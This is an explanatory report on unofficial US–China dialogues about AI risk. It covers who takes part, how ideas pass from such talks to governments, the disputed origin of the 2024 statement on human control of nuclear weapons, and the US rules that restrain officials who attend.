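# Serving officials, retired officials and independent experts in unofficial AI talks

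## What are unofficial AI talks, and who sits at the table?

Unofficial talks on artificial intelligence are meetings at which people from rival states, chiefly the United States and China, discuss its dangers without negotiating for their governments. The participants are professors, former generals and diplomats, company staff and, at some meetings, officials who attend as private individuals. They cannot sign anything that binds a state, but they can compare how their countries understand a risk, draft wording that governments might later adopt, and keep talking when governments have stopped, as the US and Chinese governments did on AI for most of the time between May 2024 and September 2026.

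### The tracks

Diplomats classify talks by "track". Track 1 talks are official diplomacy between representatives of governments. Track 2 talks bring together people from rival states, none of whom represents a government. Track 1.5 talks include both non-officials and serving officials, who speak in a private capacity. Talks can move from one track to another. For example, unofficial contacts between Israelis and Palestinians became a negotiation between their leaderships, which led to the Oslo Accords of 1993.

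Practitioners agree on this outline but differ on how far officials may be involved. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) allows no government participation in Track II and expects officials at a Track 1.5 meeting to attend in an unofficial capacity. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, defines both terms more loosely. It excludes only "direct" governmental involvement from Track II, and it requires Track 1.5 meetings to be less formal than Track I without requiring officials to set their role aside. NTI classes the US–China nuclear dialogue of 2004 to 2019 as Track 1.5 because active officials and officers took part.

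Journalists use a third test, which is who leads the meeting. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a report on talks in May 2024, describes Track II meetings as led by non-governmental experts, which leaves open who else may attend. In the same article, a former senior US official recalls that "a Chinese official" at one session proposed, perhaps as a joke, a 75 per cent safety level for weapons. If this person held office at the time, the session was Track 1.5 by USIP's definition, whatever its organisers called it. But the American may have used "official" loosely, for a retired officer or a scholar at a state institute.

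Johnny Walsh, one of the USIP specialists, also observed that academic exchanges of a kind that has always taken place are now often called Track II. The label is therefore weak evidence of who attended a meeting. The strict usage, in which a single serving official makes a meeting Track 1.5, is more helpful for judging how ties to government affect the talks. But it still misses some of those ties. A professor who sits on a ministry's expert committee does not hold a government post, so a meeting made up entirely of such professors counts as Track II.

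### Private capacity and the Chatham House Rule

An official who speaks in a private capacity speaks as an individual and does not bind the government. The official can depart from the agreed position, and the government can disown what was said, which diplomats call deniability. According to Jennifer Staats of USIP, this lets officials go beyond their talking points, learn how the other side sees their policies, and test an idea for flaws before it enters the official process. Participants in Track II have less need of this convention because they hold no office. Staats says most of them know their government's position well, but nobody necessarily expects them to defend it.

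The Chatham House Rule governs what people may repeat after a meeting. Participants may use what they have heard, but they may not reveal who said it, what organisation the speaker belongs to, or who else was present. The rule is named after the London home of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, which drew up the first version in 1927. It is separate from speaking in a private capacity, which means that an official's remarks do not represent their government. An official can have either protection without the other, for instance by publishing a personal opinion under their own name or by stating the government's line at a meeting held under the rule.

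Organisers decide how far these protections go. The October 2025 round of a US–China dialogue on the digital economy was off the record, but its hosts published the names of all 24 delegates and a joint text with their recommendations. Outsiders still do not know who argued for what.

### Four kinds of participant

Participants in these meetings fall into four groups, based on their ties to government. A serving official holds a government or military post. A serving adviser works outside government but currently advises it, perhaps on an expert committee or as a consultant. A retired official is anyone who used to hold a government or military post, regardless of age. An independent expert is a scientist or scholar with no current government role and no past official role relevant to the talks.

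Real careers fit these definitions badly. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, counts as a retired official because he joined a Track II series with Chinese experts around 2020, just after leaving the service. But DefenseScoop reported that before the Thailand meeting in May 2024, the American team briefed Pentagon policy and technology offices on its plans and had arranged to discuss the results with them afterwards. Someone who consults a ministry before and after each round is doing part of an adviser's work, even without that title.

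Colin Kahl has moved between government and academia several times, though his current titles alone would suggest an academic. After posts in the Obama administration he worked at Stanford University, returned to government in 2021 as President Biden's under secretary of defense for policy, and left in 2023. By January 2025 he was a professor at Stanford and a scholar at the Washington think tank Brookings. He also headed the American delegation in the dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

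On the Chinese side, Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who went on to chair Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar, that the Americans proposed a dialogue to Fu at a Beijing forum in July 2019. The first session followed that October. The formal partner was an academic institution, but Fu herself did not fit a single category. When Brookings approached her, she had left the foreign ministry but was still vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress.

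### The main dialogues

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue deals with AI and national security. By January 2025 it had met 11 times, in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. It has received money from the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. The two teams found early on that they lacked common definitions for basic terms, and in August 2024 they published a joint glossary. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, told the webinar that the founders feared an arms race in which neither side had a channel for explaining its intentions. They chose a bilateral format because, in Meserole's view, nuclear norms had also begun between two powers and then spread.

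The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs the digital economy dialogue, which covers AI, semiconductors and mobile networks. It hosted the eighth round with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund, in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), the agreement from that round, recommends that both governments open talks on AI safety, with a focus on testing methods that work in both countries, and set up a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control. The delegates also wanted to preserve Track II dialogues as a basis for Track 1.5 and then Track I.

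The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior computer scientists from China and the West. They began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao were among the first conveners. The scientists issue short joint statements, including one from Beijing in March 2024 on red lines for AI development.

The talks in Thailand took place in May 2024, at about the same time as the two governments' own first meeting on AI, in Geneva. They were part of a series of military talks whose participants had already worked on definitions and on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In Thailand the American side hoped to finish a set of proposed standards for testing and evaluating military AI. One part concerned how, after a fatal accident, a country could trust its rival's investigation of the weapon involved and be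 sure that the weapon would stay out of service until its makers had fixed the fault. The group planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. Kimmel doesn't say when the count was made, but it was no later than September 2026. It includes dialogues with Western countries other than the United States. People use the label "Track II" freely, so someone else could easily arrive at a different number.

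### Who was in the room in October 2025

The digital economy agreement ends with a list of both delegations, 16 Chinese members and eight American, so we can check the four kinds of participant against a real meeting. The list gives only current titles, so a first count can use the first title after each name, and a second can reclassify members whose government careers are well known.

Several participants are hard to classify. Gong Ke directs an institute for national AI strategy that is listed under the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government. He is counted below as a serving adviser, although his title does not prove that any ministry consults him. Staff of state universities and of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are counted as independent experts, because public employment is not the same as a government post. Wen Zhumu, dean of an institute of cyberspace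 security whose ownership is not listed, is also counted as an independent expert. Hao Yeli, whose first title is a seat on the expert committee of an electronics trade association, is classified under the association. Wang Hongmei, a company director who also holds an invited professorship, is classified under business.

A fifth row is necessary, since executives, investors and the staff of trade associations and non-profits are neither officials nor scholars.

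| Kind of participant | Chinese, by title | Chinese, with known careers | American, by title | American, with known careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving official | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serving adviser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retired official | 0 | at least 1 | 0 | at least 2 |
| Independent expert | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Business, association or non-profit | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

None of the delegates' listed titles identifies them as retired officials, although former officials took part, according to the agreement's opening paragraph. Both delegation leaders were among them. Dennis Blair, listed as a visiting professor in North Carolina, is a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Pacific and later served as Director of National Intelligence. Xu Lin, listed as chairman of the Green Fund, was a senior official at China's economic planning commission. The third delegate reclassified as a retired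 official is Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee, who worked as a State Department lawyer in the 1970s when the two countries were establishing diplomatic relations. It is arguable whether a post he left more than forty years ago still matters, and a stricter count would put him back in the last row. The figures for retired officials are minimums, because other delegates may have held official posts that their titles do not show.

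No serving official appears on either side, so the meeting was Track II on the strict definition as well as in name. The delegations differed in makeup: scholars were more than half of the Chinese side, while most of the Americans came from companies, investment firms, trade bodies and the host organisation. On the second count, up to ten of the 24 delegates were neither officials nor experts in the usual sense. Companies build the systems under discussion, so an account of these talks that leaves out business will miss people who know a good deal about those systems.

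### The official channel

These dialogues run alongside government talks that have started, stopped and started again. Researchers at Fudan University trace the government talks to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco to begin them. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign-policy officials there. In November 2024 the two presidents endorsed human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but formal talks on AI risk then lapsed.

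Official AI talks between the US and China resumed under President Trump. During his visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They took place four months after the visit, on 20 September in Manhattan. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the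 two countries' trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The move to trade consultations matters to unofficial participants because a retired officer whose former colleagues work at the Pentagon may now need to reach the Treasury.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. The governments agreed on a continuing dialogue, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person on the Chinese negotiating side who said that time had been very short and that specifics would have to wait for November. The commentary, whose writer had also spoken to core participants in Track II talks, suggested that the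 two sides should first settle what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report and how quickly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still listed it as scheduled for that month. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December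 at the G20 summit in Miami.

Now that officials are talking again, an organiser of unofficial talks can choose between serving officials and independent scholars, a choice that hardly arose during the freeze. A serving official could take a good idea straight into the government's preparations for the next round of official talks, but has a position to defend and a job to lose. A scholar without those constraints may speak more freely but then find nobody in government to tell. What do unofficial talks gain and lose when a participant has a current tie to government?

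## How does something said in unofficial talks reach a government?

A tie to government may help a participant at one stage of unofficial talks and hold them back at another, so this section follows a remark from the meeting to an official's decision. Conflict researchers call this process "transfer". *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) quotes Ronald Fisher's definition, which covers both effects, such as a changed attitude, and outcomes, such as a framework for negotiation, that pass from unofficial meetings into official decision-making. Effects are harder to trace, because an official who thinks differently about a rival after talking to a returning participant may never write it down.

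### From the briefing to the decision

Before the talks, an official who wants to test a proposal can ask a trusted participant to raise it and report how the other side reacts, according to *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a Princeton University study of Middle East talks based partly on interviews with 80 organisers and participants. The official learns something about the other side's limits without offering anything.

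Experts also prepare among themselves. Before the early rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, each team sent the other memos on how it understood particular topics. Chris Meserole told the Brookings webinar that the most useful memos covered how AI systems fail. He explained that if each side thinks the other doesn't know about these failures, it expects the other to rush and has a reason to skimp on its own safeguards. Xiao Qian said the Chinese side had a pool of more than 20 experts who held their own meetings, and that some of them did not attend every round. Some of what a delegation says therefore comes from people the other side rarely meets.

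Organisers try to get participants away from prepared positions. For the dialogue, Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, wrote scenarios in which an accident occurred and nobody could tell whether China or the United States had caused it. Participants could then discuss how to contain the crisis without first defending their own armed forces. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

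Meserole gave dinners and side conversations much of the credit for the personal trust that kept the dialogue going when the pandemic moved it online. Participants can also use these occasions to ask whether a colleague meant what they said in the session or felt obliged to say it.

Participants then go home, where they may forget what they learned or keep quiet about it. Rouhana calls the forgetting "unlearning" in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, a review of research on workshops between people from societies in conflict. Rouhana helped run a series of workshops for high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians, and saw signs at each meeting that participants could not always apply earlier insights to new events, particularly when relations between the two sides were bad. Others remember but soften the message because they fear that colleagues will accuse them of siding with the enemy. Rouhana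 warns that the insight loses much of its effect once they have added enough qualifications. An American who comes back from Beijing with a point in China's favour faces some of the same pressure, as does a Chinese scholar coming back from a meeting with Americans.

Finally, an official has to decide whether to do anything. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said on Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II explores ideas rather than policies. He thinks officials need this outside work because they have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies of their own. Ryan Hass, the podcast's host and another former official, had heard scepticism about Track II both inside government and since leaving it. Officials may still use an idea they once rejected after the leadership or the balance of power changes. Rouhana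 calls this a latency effect, and adds that the idea may equally be lost for good.

### Carrying ideas up to leaders and out to the public

Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020), in *Transfer 2.0*, use "upward transfer" for ideas from a workshop that reach official negotiators and "downward transfer" for those that reach the public and change opinion. Ideas can also move sideways into other unofficial talks. The American team in the Thailand talks was attempting upward transfer when it arranged to report to Pentagon offices. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, which anyone can read online, is closer to downward transfer. The two aims can conflict, since people speak less freely when they expect publication. Meserole said that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams published nothing for the first few years, and that this took pressure off the conversation.

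Most of the evidence on what works comes from the Middle East. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, catalogued 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed people who had run them. The organisers preferred to reach decision-makers by inviting the right participants, often a mixture of politically influential people and experts. But most organisers had only a vague idea of what these participants would do once they got home, and inviting the right people was not enough. Contacting the official negotiators and mediators directly seemed to work best, along with getting people from the unofficial talks into the official ones, often as advisers. One Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David negotiations, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas there.

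Even well-connected projects had limited results. Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four such projects on water and Jerusalem and found that they influenced the negotiating process more than its outcome. She observed successful transfer to an outcome only once, when the organisers carried out their strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information and political leaders were willing. Transfer was less successful when ideas or people reached the negotiations from only one side. The same could happen with AI if American participants brief the Treasury but their Chinese counterparts cannot reach the commerce ministry. American officials would then arrive at the next round with a proposal that the Chinese delegation has never considered.

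Upward transfer also needs official talks to feed into. Paffenholz and Hashem drew on interviews with 31 people involved in talks on Yemen and Syria and found that transfer had mostly failed, mainly because the official negotiations had stalled. AI experts were in a similar position for more than two years after May 2024. But the US and Chinese governments kept making their own AI policies, which an adviser could still try to influence.

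### Military communications after 2022

The most useful American account of how ideas move from unofficial talks to a government concerns military communications rather than AI. China cut off direct talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, says she and her colleagues floated ideas in Track II dialogues about the level at which military talks might resume and what they might cover. She says they then took the ideas back into formal channels and negotiated. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military dialogue at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

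In this sequence, serving officials chose the ideas, arranged for the other side to hear them and negotiated the result. Beran does not identify who spoke at the talks. An official may have attended in a private capacity, or officials may have asked a retired colleague or a scholar to speak for them, as Allen and colleagues describe. Someone on the Chinese side presumably reported the ideas to Beijing, since there was little point in raising them otherwise. A serving adviser or a retired official would have been well placed to do it. Independent experts may have contributed their own proposals, or only provided an occasion for the two sides to meet.

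The ideas in Beran's account began inside the US government, were raised in the unofficial talks and then returned to the government. Fisher's definition of transfer covers only the last of these steps. The episode is therefore good evidence that officials use Track II to test proposals, but weak evidence that outsiders change what officials want. How much the testing achieved is also unclear, because both governments had other reasons to restore military contact and might have done so at Woodside anyway.

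### The disputed origin of the 2024 nuclear statement

Jack Shanahan makes a bigger claim in the same NPR report. He says only years of quiet Track II dialogue on the subject made it possible for Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima in November 2024, to endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl was more careful in the Brookings webinar two months later. He said the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had revealed agreement on the principle and that the team was proud to see the presidents endorse it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for those talks, credited their glossary.

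The dates give Shanahan some support. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019, and Schneider recalls that even the first attempt at scenarios included nuclear use. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* appeared in early 2024, after the dialogue's February round and before the governments met in Geneva that May. It reported a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries had therefore agreed on the principle at least six months before the presidents did. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written after Woodside, the two governments themselves seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI.

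But officials were already working on the same idea before Brookings published that consensus. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly suggested that nuclear powers could require a human in the loop for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported. Before the Woodside summit that November, the press reported that a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads was coming. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the two sides were ready for a formal agreement, and the summit produced none.

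Biden's aides said afterwards that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. The two had been meeting since early 2023, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). After they met in Bangkok in January 2024, Magnier's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reported progress towards official talks on AI. Those talks, held in Geneva, went badly. Hass calls them "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

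Sullivan (2026) estimates in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate, but in a PBS interview he said nearly a year. Counting back from Lima, the longer estimate puts the start before Woodside and the shorter one soon after it. Either way, officials were already negotiating when Brookings reported the experts' agreement. Forrest's version fits the dates even less well, because the glossary came out only in August 2024, and none of the first six terms the teams had discussed that February was specifically nuclear.

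The United States did not need persuading, because it had already committed itself to human control over nuclear decisions, as Lawfare points out. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the Biden administration restated the policy in October 2024. China's agreement needs explaining, because shortly before Lima it had refused to sign a document in Seoul with similar language, as a reporter reminded Sullivan in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). When asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and he did not mention Track II.

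Sullivan's later article gives a diplomatic explanation. He writes that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would separate China from Moscow. If that was the obstacle, convincing Chinese experts that machines should not launch nuclear weapons would not have removed it. China's refusal in Seoul fits this account, since it soon accepted in a bilateral statement what it had declined to sign in a wider group. But China may have had other objections to the Seoul document.

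Other explanations are possible. Lima was the last meeting between Biden and Xi as presidents, and a short declaration was an easy way to end on a success; Brookings notes that it was not a formal agreement. The Chinese participants may have accepted the principle in Track II because Beijing already held it privately, in which case influence ran from government to experts. Two groups could also easily have reached such a simple idea separately, and Sullivan himself says it would be hard to find a reasonable person who disagreed with it.

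The wording is weak evidence that the unofficial talks influenced what the presidents said. Sullivan's 2023 suggestion covered command, control and deployment, while the presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their phrase is close to the one in Brookings' report of the Track II consensus. Chinese negotiators may have taken it from their own experts, or they may just as easily have bargained the American text down to the one point that nobody disputed.

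Documents from the Chinese side would best settle the question. A report from Tsinghua to the foreign ministry or the military, dated before the negotiators accepted the wording and cited in their instructions, would support Shanahan. Successive drafts showing that the wording came from Sullivan's staff and that China gradually dropped its objections would support Sullivan. Evidence that Beijing told its experts to accept the principle before a Track II round would show that the government was leading the experts. Governments seldom release such papers, so separate interviews with negotiators from both countries are a more realistic test.

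There is better evidence from the Iranian nuclear negotiations. Allen and colleagues compared proposals from unofficial US–Iranian talks with the interim agreement of November 2013. The unofficial proposals of April 2013 would have capped uranium enrichment at between 3.5 and 5 per cent, and in the agreement Iran committed not to enrich above 5 per cent. People as well as ideas moved from unofficial to official talks. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, and Puneet Talwar, a White House official, had both taken part in Track II talks before working on the official negotiations. Kahl moved from the Pentagon to the unofficial talks.

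The evidence does not support Shanahan's "only possible". The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had also agreed by early 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should operate under human oversight and comply with the laws of war. The presidents endorsed neither point in Lima, so expert agreement was not enough. More plausibly, Track II gave some Chinese experts years to think about the nuclear principle, which made it easier for officials to accept once they had their own reasons.

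Participants also have a motive to claim more influence than this. Rouhana warns that practitioners tend to overestimate their own impact. For example, Herbert Kelman, who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, argued that they had contributed to the Oslo Accords by preparing future negotiators, supplying ideas and improving the political atmosphere. Rouhana found no clear empirical evidence for this. Sullivan has a similar motive to credit his own negotiations.

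### Speaking, carrying and being believed

A calculation with invented numbers shows why organisers might want people with different ties in the same meeting. Suppose a government's plan for reporting AI accidents would fail because companies would report too late, and saying so is awkward. The criticism can affect the plan only if someone makes it, someone passes it to an official who can act on it, and the official believes it. Multiplying the three chances gives the chance that all three happen.

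A serving adviser has a position to protect, so the chance that they will speak is 0.2, but they can easily reach the right official and have a good chance of being believed. A retired official is more willing to speak, with a chance of 0.6, but has fewer contacts and may seem out of date.

| Who speaks and who carries | Said | Carried | Believed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser does both | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.144 |
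| Retiree does both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Retiree speaks, adviser carries | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.432 |
| The same, but the retiree is guarded in front of the adviser | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.144 |

The retiree and the adviser are equally useful alone and three times as useful together, because each takes the step that the other does badly. The adviser's two steps multiply to 0.72, so the mixed meeting loses its advantage only if the adviser's presence cuts the retiree's candour from 0.6 to 0.2 (0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, the same as either alone).

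The mixed result assumes that officials judge a point by the person who brings it. If they ask where it came from and believe it only as much as they would believe the retiree, the result falls to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.324. That is still more than double the result for either person alone, but the retiree's candour now has to stay above about 0.27 for the pair to do better than one person alone.

The adviser could also stay away and talk to the retiree afterwards. This protects the retiree's candour but adds a step where the point may get lost. If the retiree has a 0.7 chance of passing it on, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.30. A later conversation is therefore better than a mixed meeting if the adviser's presence would lower the retiree's candour below 0.42.

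The sum treats every point as equally valuable. It also assumes that an adviser is as willing to repeat an embarrassing remark as a harmless one, when the most candid remarks are probably the ones an adviser would least like to repeat. It ignores the softening that Rouhana describes, so a point that arrives in a much weaker form still counts in full. It includes only one government, although a joint measure needs both. Finally, it covers whether an official believes a point but not whether the official acts on it. An official may accept that companies would report too late and still keep the plan because the minister has already announced it.

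## What can serving officials and advisers contribute, and what can they not say?

Someone who works on a government's AI policy knows which parts of it are still undecided. Before official talks on AI incidents, an official might know that one ministry objects to a 24-hour reporting deadline, or that a minister has already turned down joint investigations. Outside experts can rarely find this out, and may spend months on a proposal the government rejected long ago. The ideas on military communications that Sarah Beran's team raised in unofficial talks were useful partly because they concerned questions that were still open. The team could also report the answers directly to the people who wanted them, who were the same people who would negotiate.

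Serving officials and advisers also have a sense of what their government would refuse. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told NPR that unofficial talks make policy circles more aware of the other side's red lines. An official can warn a group against designing an inspection scheme that the armed forces would never allow. But this knowledge goes out of date. China refused in Seoul to endorse human control over nuclear weapons, then agreed to it in Lima. A Chinese official who told an unofficial meeting between those two events that Beijing would not endorse it would have described the policy at the time correctly but misled participants about what was possible.

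### Why people in office hold back

Secrecy makes it hard for serving officials to discuss some of the subjects they know best. Suppose a Chinese professor asks an American officer whether a certain AI model helps to choose military targets. An American scholar with no access to secrets can guess, but listeners would take the officer's guess as confirmation. The officer also cannot correct a false rumour if the truth is secret. A careful officer declines all such questions, because people would learn something from which ones the officer chose to answer.

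Some officials need permission to speak. Officers from China's missile force first attended the US–China nuclear talks as observers and later came "with permission to join discussions", according to Li (2011), in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue*. Li also describes preparatory meetings before each round, where these officers and other Chinese experts discussed their positions frankly. Americans at the talks would therefore have heard the outcome of a debate already held in Beijing.

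Fear for one's career is harder to document, but the incentive to stay quiet is clear. An official who admits that their own side tests military AI badly may help both countries but hurts their own chances of promotion. The Chatham House Rule offers little protection, because the people most likely to harm an official's career are colleagues, some of whom may be at the same table.

Those colleagues may also write reports. A former senior US official in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that every meeting surely includes somebody whose job is to collect information on the Americans. The former official did not mind, because the Americans wanted to get information across and Chinese intelligence would get it to Beijing faster. But a Chinese participant who is thinking of disagreeing with Beijing has good reason to worry about being reported.

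Finally, listeners may mistake a serving official's passing thought for a policy announcement. An official who wonders aloud whether both countries could pause a type of weapon test may have to spend days explaining that it was not an offer. An official who attends in a private capacity can deny having spoken for the government, but saying nothing new is the safest way to avoid the misunderstanding.

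### American rules on contact and attendance

The main American rule on foreign contact is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), known as SEAD 3. It covers people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position, including consultants and outside experts. Before an unofficial trip abroad, they must normally submit an itinerary and obtain approval. They must also list the foreign governments, companies or citizens they plan to meet, explain why, and report any unplanned contacts after the trip. Their agency can refuse permission if it thinks the risk is unacceptable. Someone who ignores the rules can lose their clearance and, in many cases, their job as a result.

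The rules on contact matter more for a long series of talks. Americans with security clearances do not need to report limited or casual public contact with foreigners. They must report a continuing association that involves affection or personal obligation, and any contact that includes an exchange of personal information. ClearanceJobs' *Has the definition of a reportable foreign contact changed* (2019) notes that the last requirement was new in 2017, and calls the older test, whether a bond exists, somewhat subjective. Under these rules, a cleared American would not have to report a handshake at a conference but would have to report a friendship formed over the dinners that Chris Meserole valued. Reporting it is legal and often routine, but having to do so still gives a cautious person a reason to skip the dinner.

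SEAD 3 also requires people with clearances to alert their agency to any activity that raises doubts about whether a colleague should keep a clearance. This duty covers security concerns, which do not include an American criticising US chip controls in front of Chinese scholars. But a participant may not want to rely on a colleague to make that distinction.

The government does not appear to have revised SEAD 3 since it took effect. In December 2020 a federal rule, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), applied SEAD 3's reporting requirements to cleared staff of government contractors, who may include employees of AI companies that work for the Pentagon. Guidance from DCSA, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, also requires a security briefing before any foreign travel, personal or business (*Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat*).

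The Pentagon has its own, newer limits on attending outside events. In July 2025, after pulling its officials from the Aspen Security Forum, it began to vet every event that invited them. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) quotes its spokesman as saying that it did not want to lend its name to forums that ran counter to the administration's values. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed with a memo on 15 September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the memo favours events with "broad audiences" and lets the department turn down hosts who have not shown professionalism. It also promises to engage with institutions that disagree with the department. An organiser of unofficial talks could appeal to that promise, but a closed meeting of two dozen people would not have a broad audience.

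The U.S. Marine Corps' *Implementation of Department of the Navy Guidance on Marine Corps Personnel Participation* (2025), which applies the memo to the Marines, requires written approval even for "mere attendance" in an official capacity at an event with a non-federal host. A colonel must send a request to the first general or senior civilian executive in the chain of command. The request must identify the host and, if known, the other participants, explain the benefits, and state whether the meeting follows the Chatham House Rule. The order directs approving officials to be selective.

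It covers attendance in an official capacity, which probably includes an officer who speaks in a private capacity at a Track 1.5 meeting but travels on duty and at public expense. An officer who went as a private citizen, on leave, would instead come under SEAD 3's rules on unofficial travel and would need approval for the trip.

The Pentagon's limits were still in force in November 2026. ABC News' *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the 2025 restrictions had kept Pentagon officials away from the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada, which defence secretaries from both parties used to attend. Senator Mike Rounds said at the forum that staff had to ask permission before taking part in think-tank events, and that he expected little change from the past year or so. *Pentagon moves to limit social activities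 with Canadian troops* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Hegseth signed a further memo that month limiting conferences and social activities with Canadian personnel. Since these limits apply even to a close ally, an officer who wants to attend a private meeting with Chinese experts is unlikely to get permission more easily.

These limits do not bind the Treasury, whose secretary led the American side in the AI talks of September 2026. SEAD 3 applies across the executive branch, so a Treasury official with a clearance would still have to report travel and contacts. But organisers who want a serving American to take part may now find it easier to recruit economic officials than soldiers.

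### Do part-time advisers escape these restraints?

A professor who advises a government for a few days a month seems to avoid the problem. Gong Ke, of the digital economy dialogue, may be one example. China's science ministry chose Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in 2019 to chair its expert committee on AI governance, and he has taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, another participant, has chaired an international report on AI safety that the British government commissioned. None of these roles is a government post as Beran's was. The roles also differ. Bengio's report served many governments, so he had no single national position to defend.

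How free an American adviser is depends largely on whether they have a clearance.

| Restraint | Serving official with a clearance | Part-time adviser with a clearance | Adviser without a clearance or sensitive post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets to protect | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| Approval for private travel abroad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports on close foreign contacts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pentagon approval to attend a think-tank event | Yes, for Pentagon staff | Only if employed as staff | No |
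| Pressure to defend the official line | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Main thing at risk | Job and promotion | Clearance and consultancy | Future invitations to advise |

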